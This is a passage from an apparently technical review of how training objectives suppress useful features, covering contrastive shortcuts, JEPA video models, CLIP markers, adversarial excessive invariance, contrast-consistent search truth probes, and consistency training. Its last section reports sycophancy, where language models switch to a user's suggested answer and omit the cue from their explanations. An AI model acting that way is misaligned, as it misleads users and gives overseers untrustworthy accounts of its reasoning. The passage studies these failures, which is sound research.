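A harder matching task might prevent shortcuts, so Robinson and colleagues made the task harder by lowering the temperature and by choosing negatives that resemble x. On the images with three features, the model then represented shape and texture better but colour worse.

They explain the trade with a second proof. Suppose all the candidates in every question have the same colour as x, but the colour varies from question to question, so colour can't help the network choose between candidates. To reach the lowest loss, the network must spread the codes of red pictures evenly over the whole sphere, and do the same for blue pictures. Red and blue pictures then have identical code distributions, so the network has suppressed colour. Hard negatives push training partway towards this situation.

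Their remedy, *implicit feature modification*, keeps the original questions and adds a harder version of each. It shifts the codes of the candidates in whatever direction raises the loss most, up to a distance ε. That direction always lies along the code of x itself, so the shift amounts to subtracting ε from the right candidate's similarity and adding ε to all the others:

ℓ_ε = −ln [ exp((s⁺ − ε)/τ) / ( exp((s⁺ − ε)/τ) + Σᵢ exp((sᵢ⁻ + ε)/τ) ) ]

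Training uses the average of ℓ and ℓ_ε. A network that already separates images well by colour can barely lower ℓ any further. In ℓ_ε, each wrong candidate counts for exp(2ε/τ) times as much relative to the right one, so learning other features can still lower the loss. With ε = 0.1, this factor is about 1.5 at τ = 0.5 and 55 at τ = 0.05. Because the average includes ℓ, training also still rewards encoding colour.

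On the three-feature images, the method improved colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures that Robinson and colleagues tried. The gains were smaller on natural images, where accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet rose from 80.4% to 81.1%. On lung scans, the features could explain 61.5% of the variation in one breathing measure, up from 56.6%.

### Static backgrounds in video

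In video, the two views can be successive frames, and the easiest thing to match is whatever stays still. Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, trained JEPAs on short videos of a dot moving around a square. An encoder turned the first frame into a code, and a second network used that code and the dot's movements to predict the codes of the later frames. They trained with either InfoNCE or VICReg, which includes terms to prevent collapse.

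Sobal and colleagues placed random noise or a small photograph behind the dot. The background changed with every frame in some videos and stayed fixed in others. They then tried to read the dot's position from the predicted codes with a linear probe. This worked when the background kept changing but failed for both losses when it was fixed, even after they had tuned the settings separately for each kind and level of noise.

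The encoder could score perfectly by copying some of the background's noise values into the code and ignoring the dot. The next frame has the same background, so the prediction error is zero. The noise differs from video to video and its values are independent, so the code also satisfies VICReg's variance and covariance terms.

A version with three dots makes it clearer what each objective keeps. The model knew the movements of one dot, another moved unpredictably, and the third stayed still. Errors are fractions of the square's side, and always guessing the centre gives about 0.3:

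| Training objective | Error on the controlled dot | Error on the still dot |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with InfoNCE | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Reconstructing the frames | 0.021 | 0.026 |
| Inferring the movement from two codes | 0.035 | 0.272 |
| No training | 0.235 | 0.265 |

VICReg training left the model worse at locating the controlled dot than an untrained network. A model trained to infer the movement between frames located the controlled dot well but not the still one, whose position is irrelevant to that task. Only the model trained with reconstruction encoded the positions of both dots. Sobal and colleagues suggest that a model trained on dash-cam footage might similarly encode clouds instead of traffic, but they tested only toy videos.

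*H-JEPA* (2026) objects that a perfect score for copying the background doesn't mean that copying scores higher than the alternatives, since a better encoder might score just as well. It adds that the original argument covers only Gaussian noise and a predictor that returns its input unchanged. It offers an argument without these restrictions and uses it to justify training its own model with an added loss for inferring movements. In its analysis, a clock or a fan is as much of a distraction as a still background, because its motion is predictable.

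The problem persists in newer work. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) tested the InfoNCE version of Sobal and colleagues' model on a randomly moving dot in noise, along with a second contrastive architecture, and found that the standard objective failed in much the same way in both.

### A shared marker in images and captions

A caption can also serve as a view of an image. CLIP, OpenAI's image-text model, trains an image encoder and a text encoder to give an image and its caption similar codes. Because a caption leaves out most of what the image shows, the two views share far less information than two crops of the same image do.

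In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2024), Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues gave each image a number, overlaid it on the picture as handwritten digits, and added the same digits to the end of each of the image's five captions. They fine-tuned CLIP on these pairs and trained a much smaller model, VSE++, from scratch. They then tested the models on finding the right caption for a picture and the right picture for a caption.

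VSE++ and CLIP both scored perfectly when the test data contained markers. When Bleeker and colleagues removed the markers, VSE++ scored zero. CLIP scored lower than it had before fine-tuning, so it had lost some of its ability to match pictures by their content. The damage grew with the number of distinct markers in the training data.

The markers did harm because each image shared one with its caption, which is what InfoNCE rewards, and not because they spoiled the pictures or the text. When Bleeker and colleagues trained models with markers on only the images or only the captions, CLIP's scores did not drop, and VSE++ lost a little only when the markers were on the captions.

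They also prove that InfoNCE can't teach an image encoder everything that an image's several captions describe. If one caption mentions a red car and another only a car, the colour is not common to both. The proof assumes that training on one caption removes everything that caption leaves out from the image's encoding. Real training switches between captions and may not remove all of it at each step, so the experiment is stronger evidence than the theorem.

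Bleeker and colleagues tried two remedies, the first of which was implicit feature modification. The second trained the model to use its encoding of a caption to predict a separate language model's encoding of the same caption, to keep the text encoder from discarding the caption's content. Both reduced the damage, but neither raised scores to the level of models trained without markers.

### Later remedies and their limits

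Later methods try to make the network learn features it has missed. In *Feature Dropout*, Tamkin and colleagues (2022) argue that altering images helps by keeping one feature from crowding out the rest, as well as by teaching invariance. Their method alters the input to disrupt the features the network already uses.

Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Unlearned*, train a series of encoders instead. After ordinary contrastive training, they cluster the images by their codes. If the first encoder relied on colour, each cluster will contain images of similar colours. The next encoder is trained only with negatives from the same cluster as x, so colour no longer helps tell them apart and the encoder has to rely on other features. After several rounds, they concatenate the codes from all the encoders.

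This design uses the trade-off that Robinson and colleagues proved. A later encoder may well lose colour, but the first encoder's part of the code still contains it. In one long run on photographs paired with handwritten digits, the fifth round's encoder suddenly switched from encoding digits to encoding photographs. Digits became harder to recover from its output, but the joined code still contained both.

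Zhang, Lan and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones, including one that varies the temperature during training. The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier on two of their datasets, and the average over all eight of their tasks:

| Method | Shape, in the three-feature images | Photograph, when paired with a digit | Digit, when paired with a photograph | Average of eight tasks |
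|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SimCLR | 81% | 29% | 98% | 83% |
| Implicit feature modification | 99% | 11% | 99% | 82% |
| Varying temperature | 93% | 9% | 99% | 77% |
| Feature dropout | 75% | 78% | 86% | 82% |
| Multistage training | 100% | 87% | 99% | 93% |

Random guessing would score 10% on the photographs. Implicit feature modification almost completely fixed the shape problem but didn't improve results on the photographs. Feature dropout improved results on the photographs but worsened them on digits and shapes. On average, none of the three earlier remedies beat plain SimCLR, which suggests that a remedy developed on one pair of competing features may not work on another. The multistage method had some advantages in this comparison, because it trained for three rounds of 200 epochs, while implicit feature modification and feature dropout trained for only 200 epochs, and its classifier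 could use three encoders.

They also applied the method to CLIP and tested it on MMVP, a benchmark of image pairs that differ in some clear way, such as a rabbit facing left and a rabbit facing right. The model must match each image to the right description. OpenAI's original model averaged 20.0%. After three further rounds of training on 12 million image-text pairs, the joined encoders averaged 32.6%.

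The benchmark uses image pairs chosen because CLIP encodes them almost identically, so the low starting score overstates how often CLIP misses such differences. It does confirm that suppression occurs in a large model trained on ordinary captions, without planted markers. Most of the improvement came from the first extra round, which reached 29.6% on its own. Accuracy on colour and appearance doubled from 40.0% to 80.0%, but accuracy on orientation and direction fell from 26.7% to 6.7%. The steps between scores suggest that each category has only 15 items, which is a small sample. Orientation accuracy may have fallen because captions seldom mention which way an animal is facing. If so, the image and its caption don't share that feature, and harder negatives give the encoder no reason to learn it.

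## Robust digit classifiers that miss real changes to the digit

In most of the cases so far, the views of a picture contained the same evidence, and the network could ignore it. Adversarial training can fail differently because some of its views contain evidence that differs from the original picture's. The network is trained with labels, but they are wrong for those views.

Engineers developed this training to counter *adversarial examples*, inputs altered so slightly that people see no difference but a classifier changes its answer. It minimises

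E[ max L(f(x + δ), y) ], with the maximum over all changes δ of size at most ε

where x is a training image, y its label and L the cross-entropy. An attack searches for the change that raises the loss most, and the network then trains on the altered image with the original label. *Certified* training adds a proof, for individual images, that no change within ε can alter the answer. Both methods demand a constant label within a fixed distance of each training image, so every image within that distance is effectively a view. They assume that none of these views belongs to another class.

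### When the distance is too large

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, study what happens when that assumption fails. For each image x, they define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change that makes people see a different class. If the training distance ε is smaller than ε*(x), the model may still change its answer under somewhat larger changes that people consider harmless. If ε is larger, a model that keeps the same label for every change within ε must give the old label to an image that people read as something else, an error called excessive invariance. Similarly, language models trained to disregard hints can learn to discount correct hints too.

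A better distance measure would solve the problem if it always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as classification itself. With one labelled example per class, anyone who had the measure could classify every image perfectly by picking the nearest example.

### How they altered the digits

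They tested this on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, with pixel brightness from 0 to 1. They measured the distance between images in two ways: ℓ0 distance is the number of pixels that change, and ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 therefore lets every pixel change by up to 30% of the full brightness range.

For the ℓ0 alterations, a program took a test digit, such as an 8, and rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of other digits to find the closest match, perhaps a 3. The pixels that differed strongly between the two images formed several clusters, only some of which mattered for turning the 8 into a 3. The program tried every combination of clusters and used a generative model to pick the result that looked most like a real digit. Successful alterations changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

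For the simpler ℓ∞ alterations, the program moved each pixel by at most 0.3 or 0.4 towards its value in a chosen image of another digit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. None of these procedures used a classifier, so the same images could test every model.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on the same new digit. All the labellers agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered images.

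| Alteration | Success rate, automatic | Success rate, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 55% | – |
| ℓ∞, limit 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, limit 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

At a limit of 0.4, a person with an image editor could change most digits into other digits. A model that keeps its label constant over that distance must misclassify the edited images.

### How often the models agreed with people

Tramèr and colleagues next took the images that most labellers said had changed to a different digit and measured how often several models gave the new label. The table shows the results for four of these models. The adversarially trained models differ in their measure of distance (ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance), and Binary-ABS is a defence that uses a different method.

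| Model | Unaltered digits | ℓ0 | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ∞, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99% | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ up to 0.3 | 99% | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 up to 2 | 99% | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS | 99% | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The undefended model often failed too, but every robust model tested did worse on all three kinds of alteration. Agreement was lower at 0.3 than at 0.4 because a smaller change that still convinces people is less likely to change a model's answer. The 0.3 column is also based on few images, since most alterations of that size failed to convince people.

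A model that misses the new digit might be predicting a third digit, so these scores don't prove that it kept the old label. A certified model provides more direct evidence. Its developers had proved that it would give the correct original label on at least 87% of test images under any ℓ∞ change up to 0.4. On all 100 automatic alterations of that size, including the failed ones, it gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

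Those figures match the shares of alterations that failed to change the digit for people, 63% and 12%. The model seems to have agreed with the labellers almost only where they still saw the original digit. The proof correctly guaranteed that the model would keep the original label within the certified distance, so the model is certain to misclassify any different digit in that range.

Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with ℓ∞ limits from 0 to 0.4. The higher the limit, the less often the network's labels for the altered digits matched people's. The excessive invariance extended further beyond the training limit than the robustness did. A network trained at 0.3 classified 92% of images correctly under attacks of that size but only 7% at 0.4, while a network trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on digits altered by 0.3 or more. Even training limits below 0.1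 made networks more vulnerable to these alterations.

### Why test accuracy stays high

All of these models scored 99% on unaltered digits. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to *overly robust features*, which predict the label in the dataset but stay the same even when a change is large enough to alter the digit's true class.

One example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. In MNIST, this count predicts fairly well whether a digit is an 8, though it should be little evidence of that. The images are almost entirely black and white, so a change of 0.4 can raise a black pixel only to 0.4 and lower a white one only to 0.6. Neither crosses 0.5, so the count stays the same, even though people can see a grey stroke of brightness 0.4.

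They make the argument precisely with an artificial task. The true class z is +1 or −1, and two of the features are

- x₁ = z/2, which defines the class
- x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise

In the real world, k is large. With k = 100, for example, x₂ matches the class only 50.5% of the time. Collecting and cleaning a dataset removes unusual examples, so the model represents the resulting data with a k close to 1. With k = 1.02, x₂ matches the class 99% of the time.

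Suppose a classifier is trained to keep its answer constant under changes of up to 0.99 in each feature. A change of just over 0.5 can reverse the sign of x₁ and therefore the true class. A classifier that uses x₁ correctly changes its answer, but the training objective counts this as an error. A classifier that uses x₂ keeps its answer, because reversing x₂ takes a change of at least 1. It therefore scores 99% on the cleaned test data, even under attack, although an attacker can always make it disagree with the true class.

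This failure can't show up in the test data because they come from the same cleaned source as the training data. MNIST's digits are centred and straightened, and Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an unlimited supply of such digits might not include their altered ones. If the training set contained two images of different classes within the training distance of each other, no model could meet the robustness requirement on both.

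Their account suggests that varying the features that should not matter would partly fix the problem. They trained networks on digits that an attacker first rotated and shifted slightly, then altered within the ℓ∞ limit. High robustness at large distances became harder to reach, and the networks agreed with people more often. But those trained with large limits still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

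### Excessive invariance from cross-entropy alone

The undefended network's mistakes show that a model can become too invariant without any robustness training. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) had already described this more general problem. Its definition sets no limit on how much the image changes.

To find examples, they built a network that can run backwards. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers and uses only some of them (z_s), not the rest (z_n), to choose the class. They combined z_s from one image with z_n from another and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first over all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network's error rate on ordinary ImageNet pictures was 29.5%, close to that of standard networks of the time.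 They could also produce such pictures for a conventional network that doesn't run backwards, though the outputs were only approximately equal.

They trace the problem to the cross-entropy loss. Let I(y; x) be the information that an image carries about its label. Because the network loses nothing, this splits into

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

Cross-entropy training increases the first term. Once z_s is enough to predict the label on the training data, the second term is zero, even if z_n alone could also predict the label. The loss does not reward the network for using this redundant evidence. On MNIST, a second classifier given only the unused numbers did better than the original.

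Jacobsen and colleagues added a single pixel to each MNIST training image, at a position that indicated the digit. Two networks trained with cross-entropy made no errors on these images. When the pixel was missing, the standard network had an error rate of 73.8% and the reversible network 57.1%, although the digits were intact.

Their remedy is to train a second classifier to read the label from z_n while training the main network to make that classifier fail, which pushes all the evidence about the class into z_s. This reduced the reversible network's error rate from 57.1% to 34.7%. In a harder version, where background textures revealed the digit, the rate fell only from 73.7% to 60.0%.

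Adversarial training with too large a distance penalises the network for using evidence that changes within that distance, which plain cross-entropy does not do.

### Natural images and shorter distances

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had achieved strong robustness at large distances. They argue that the conflict also exists for photographs. In one example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the picture by the same ℓ2 distance as random noise that people can't see, so any fixed ℓ2 limit allows both changes or neither.

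Later evidence shows that the demand for invariance can be too broad even at much shorter distances. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best CIFAR-10 model with the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, or about 0.03. The attack fooled the model on 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then classified those images, and the team judged that 727 of them, about 7% of the test set, no longer fitted their labels. This estimate depends on very few raters.

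However, the model did change its answer on these images. In 39% of the 727, it chose the same new class as most of the human raters, and the benchmark counted its answer as an error. So the study found a fault in what the objective demands, but did not find that the model had learned to miss real changes. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and Sriramanan, 2022) addresses the same fault at larger limits such as 16/255, where some changes alter the class for people and others don't. Its method is designed to align the model's answers with human ones during training.

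Most evidence about the models themselves concerns changes far beyond the training distance. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) started from one ImageNet photograph, for example of a goose, and moved it step by step towards another, of a terrier. At each step, they removed the part of the change that would lower the model's confidence in "goose". The final pictures looked like a terrier, but the model still classified them as "goose".

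This worked on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They then mixed each starting photograph with pairs of the final pictures and measured the average confidence in the original class. For ResNet-50, the average was 0.56 after ordinary training and 0.83 after adversarial training. For DeiT-S, a different kind of network, adversarial training lowered it from 0.68 to 0.59, and the final pictures kept visible traces of the original. Adversarial training therefore doesn't add this invariance in every architecture.

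Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, also altered images heavily without changing the label a model gave them, and found that adversarial training didn't help. But his images became colour noise rather than another object. Tramèr and colleagues' definition excludes such cases because it requires the altered image to still belong to a recognisable class.

Some findings favour robust networks over standard ones. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) generated images that a network treats as equivalent, and people recognised those from a robust network more easily than those from a standard one, although the robust network's invariances were still idiosyncratic. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used robust networks to guide changes to photographs. At an ℓ2 distance of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category,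 whereas changes guided by ordinary networks had little effect. Robust networks thus respond to some changes that people also notice, but this distance was ten times that used in training.

Robustness still doesn't guarantee agreement with people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which two robust ImageNet classifiers chose different classes, and asked 60 people to pick between the two. Each of the four classifiers they used matched people's choices about half the time, but an average of 50% was inevitable because exactly one classifier in each pair could match any given choice. Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. These models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The study tests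 where the models draw the lines between classes, not whether they miss changes within their training distance.

None of these studies repeats the full MNIST test on photographs, in which people label altered images that fall within the distance over which a model's answer stays fixed. The clearest demonstration of the learned fault therefore still comes from simple images and large distances. But the mechanism doesn't depend on simple images. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) found that invariance training suppressed responses to edits that changed the correct answer, which the researchers could compute exactly. The suppression appeared only with edits of the kind used in training, so a test with other answer-changing edits would have missed it.

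## Truth probes that settle on the wrong consistent feature

Adversarial training with too large a distance penalizes a model for changing its answer even where the right answer changes. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) instead requires the output to change when a statement is replaced by its negation. This rules out some shortcuts but leaves many others.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding the knowledge stored in a language model even when the model's output is false. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and human raters can't catch every error. CCS therefore works from the model's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute while processing a text, and uses neither labels nor the model's output.

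### How contrast-consistent search works

The method turns each yes/no question into a *contrast pair*. For "Are cats mammals?", x⁺ is "Are cats mammals? Yes" and x⁻ is "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of the two is true. The language model processes both, and a *probe*, a small classifier, turns the activations φ(x) at the end of each text into a probability that the text is true:

p(x) = σ( θ·φ(x) + b )

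The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only θ and b, and leaves the language model unchanged. The first term of the loss is

L_consistency = [ p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)) ]²

This is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text satisfies it perfectly, so Burns and colleagues added an anti-collapse term:

L_confidence = min{ p(x⁺), p(x⁻) }²

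The confidence term is zero only if one of the two probabilities is zero. The full loss is the sum of both terms, averaged over the questions. A probe that always outputs k now has a loss of (2k − 1)² + k², which is lowest at k = 0.4, where it is 0.2. A probe that gives one statement in each pair a probability of 1 and the other 0 has a loss of zero.

CCS is closely related to a consistency loss but isn't one, because it requires p to become 1 − p, whereas invariance would require the same output for both texts. But p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) both estimate the probability that the answer is "yes", and the first term penalises any difference between them. The probe's final answer is their average, rounded to yes or no. Because the loss doesn't determine which side means "true", Burns and colleagues report the higher accuracy of the two possible readings.

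### Any yes/no feature can reach the best loss

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to behave this way under negation. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that any yes/no property of the questions can do so. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The property could be that the question mentions an animal. Now take the probe with p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q):

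L_consistency = [ h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q))) ]² = 0

L_confidence = min{ h(q), 1 − h(q) }² = 0

The second line holds because, for every question, either h(q) or 1 − h(q) is zero. This probe answers "yes" to every question about animals and "no" to every other question, yet it achieves the lowest possible loss. If h(q) is 1 for every question, the probe answers "yes" to everything, so its final answer collapses completely even though p still differs between the two texts of each pair. Negation forces the probe to use the last word of the text, but the probe can combine that word with any property of the question.

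A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Take any probe and any set of yes/no answers. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the chosen one, replace p with 1 − p on both texts. The probe now gives the chosen answers, and its loss has not changed. (This proof uses a symmetric version of the confidence term, which also accepts probabilities near 1.)

Farquhar and colleagues point out that their theorems show only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express a given property, or training may not find a probe that can. Which feature the probe learns depends on the prompt, the model and the optimiser, so they tested this in practice.

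### Inserted words and a character's opinion

Their main experiments used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and a set of positive and negative film reviews. They trained CCS probes from 50 random starting points and compared them with two standard methods that have no consistency loss: PCA, which finds the direction in which the data vary most, and k-means, which sorts the data into clusters. On ordinary prompts, all three methods recovered the reviews' sentiment well.

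They then added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, the same as guessing. PCA and k-means mostly separated the Banana texts from the Shed texts instead. Many of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy and others did not, although the probes differed only in their starting weights.

A more realistic version introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the sentiment poorly. Each text ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative", so the probes may have detected only whether this answer matched Alice's, which would score just as well as tracking her opinion and would also ignore the review.

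In a third experiment, the prompt included examples in which Alice answers wrongly whenever a text is about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. It never gave her opinion on the text in question. On company texts, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, though they did well on other topics. PCA and k-means were still accurate on the company texts.

A probe trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers. Another model, a version of T5 tuned to follow instructions, resisted the distractions better, and Farquhar and colleagues had to state Alice's opinion several times to get a similar effect.

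### What the original results still show

The accuracy results that Burns and colleagues reported still stand despite the critique. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after an adjustment that split their answers evenly between the two options, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. CCS probes trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, which a quirk of one dataset can't easily explain.

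Burns and colleagues also put a list of absurdly wrong answers before each question. This lowered the direct accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, a list of correct answers had a similar effect on the models, so accuracy may have dropped because the prompt was strange, not because the model imitated false answers.

There is weaker evidence that the consistency loss explains this success. When Burns and colleagues applied PCA to the difference between the two activations in each pair, they got 70.1% accuracy, about one point less than CCS. Emmons (2023), in *Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast consistent search*, concludes that the pairs account for almost all of the performance. The two texts in a pair differ only in their last word and in whether they are true, so a method that looks for the main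 difference has a good chance of finding truth. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) report in *Still no lie detector for language models* that CCS fails to generalise in very basic ways. They argue that it is unlikely to measure a model's beliefs, even if the model has any.

### Normalisation and the choice of data

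The most obvious difference between the texts in a pair is the last word. To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and do the same for the "No" texts. After this normalisation, both groups average zero, so the average of θ·φ(x) + b is b in both. The loss alone permits a probe that confidently answers "yes" to every question, but normalisation rules it out because such a probe would need a high average for the "Yes" texts and a low average for the "No" texts.

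Laurito and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, observe that the most prominent feature left after this step may not be truth. They group similar pairs into clusters and normalise each cluster separately. If the clusters matched the Banana and Shed texts, this would exclude the random-word probe, because that probe gives the same answer for every pair in a cluster.

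Normalisation would also erase the difference between true and false if "yes" were the right answer to every question, because every "Yes" text would be true and subtracting the group averages would remove what distinguishes the groups. Suppose one activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. With balanced answers, normalisation leaves these values unchanged. If 90% of the answers are "yes", the two values in a typical pair shrink to 0.2 and −0.2, and noise or another feature can outweigh them more easily.

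Burns and colleagues tested Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) on datasets with balanced answers, but someone without labels can't check that balance. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that imbalance can harm the method, and questions whether CCS is truly unsupervised if it needs balanced data.

The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Farquhar and colleagues told Chinchilla to interpret each question literally, which improved accuracy, especially for PCA and k-means. On a dataset about the topics of texts, adding "Banana" or "Shed" did little harm to PCA and k-means, because the right answer was already the most prominent difference. Whether the method finds truth therefore depends largely on the researcher's choice of data and prompt, and the researcher cannot tell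 which choice worked without labels.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels instead of a direction in the activations. Their method, *internal coherence maximisation* (ICM), then fine-tunes the model on the labels it finds. Like the majority-vote rewards that train reasoning models to agree with their own most common answer, it uses a form of agreement in place of correct answers. For a labelled dataset D, the score is

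U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P( yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples ) − I(D)

The sum measures *mutual predictability*, which is how well the pretrained model can predict each label yᵢ from the others. I(D) counts logical contradictions, and α, initially 50, sets the balance between the two terms.

Giving every item the same label is also a degenerate solution for mutual predictability, because each label is then easy to predict from the rest. The score penalizes contradictions partly to exclude this solution. In one task, for example, the model judges which of two responses is better, and "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. With α at 50, a small gain in predictability outweighs a contradiction, so the penalty alone left many contradictions. The search therefore also tries the consistent alternatives for each contradiction and keeps the one with the highest score.

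When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency requirement, the search almost always gave every item the same label on Alpaca, the dataset of paired responses, but rarely did so on TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA rule is that two different answers to a question can't both be true, which as stated would still allow every answer to be labeled "false". On that dataset, the pretrained model's own predictions seem to be mostly what prevents uniform labels.

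ICM was much more accurate than CCS on all three main tasks:

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on human or benchmark labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Spotting misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the better response (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The CCS figures are for the best layer and the better of the two readings. But ICM fine-tunes the whole model or added matrices, while CCS trains only a probe, so the gap can't be attributed to mutual predictability alone.

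Wen and colleagues answer Farquhar and colleagues' objection with mutual predictability. This criterion narrows the choice to concepts the pretrained model can infer from examples, but truth isn't the only such concept. If every text contained Alice's opinion, labels that copied it would also be easy to predict from one another. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that ICM finds only concepts that are *salient*, or prominent, to the model. When they secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing.

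*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) models ICM and related methods as favouring sets of behaviours that are jointly likely under the pretrained model. It proves that such self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model approximates the process that generated the data well. Whether that condition holds depends on the model and the task, and can't be confirmed from the coherence of the labels.

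### Stress tests in 2026

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested CCS, PCA and several other methods on harder data, using Llama 3.1 models. It replaced ICM with a less compute-intensive method that repeatedly puts the model's own labels into the prompt as examples. Earlier work had found this method's labels about as accurate as ICM's.

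Canavan and colleagues first planted features in maths problems that asked for the correct one of two solutions. When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed most results by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. They suggest that the character's agreement lowers accuracy more because it is more salient to the model.

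They also used statements by politicians and other public claims, each labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method gave labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. Only combinations of many PCA probes avoided this. When the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods tracked toxicity at least as well as explicitness. Only the stand-in for ICM avoided this, but it failed on the political statements.

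Imbalance had less predictable effects. CCS and PCA did significantly worse when all the maths solutions in the training set were correct, as the normalisation argument predicts. But when all of them were wrong, both did about as well as with balanced data, or better, which the argument doesn't explain.

Another test mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, which have no agreed truth value. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, but all were about as confident on the political claims as on the maths. The confidence term in CCS rewards a firm choice on every pair, even when the question has no agreed answer.

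Canavan and colleagues tried combining many probes and adding labelled examples from an easier task. Both helped in some tests, but neither was reliable. They tested no method that fine-tunes the model, so their results don't show how the full version of ICM would perform. They also warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, on questions people can't answer themselves.

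## Language models trained to disregard hints

An opinion in a prompt can mislead a truth probe, and it can also change the language model's own answer. If a user adds "I believe the answer is B" to a multiple-choice question, models often switch to B, even on questions they answer correctly without the remark. Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user *sycophancy*. The models' explanations often don't mention the remark. The remark is a *cue*, because it points to an answer without giving valid evidence for it.

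Consistency training treats the question with and without the cue as two views, and trains the model to answer both alike. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) explain why the target should be the model's own answer to the question without the cue. Developers could instead fine-tune on a fixed set of good answers, but the set becomes outdated when their guidelines change, or when a weaker, older model wrote it. The model's own answer avoids both problems, but it must already be acceptable, since training only extends it to more prompts.

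### Four ways to enforce agreement

*Bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced, works on the output text. Let x₀ be the question without the cue and x the same question with it. The original model, with weights θ₀, writes a response y to x₀. Training then makes the same response more probable when the cue is present:

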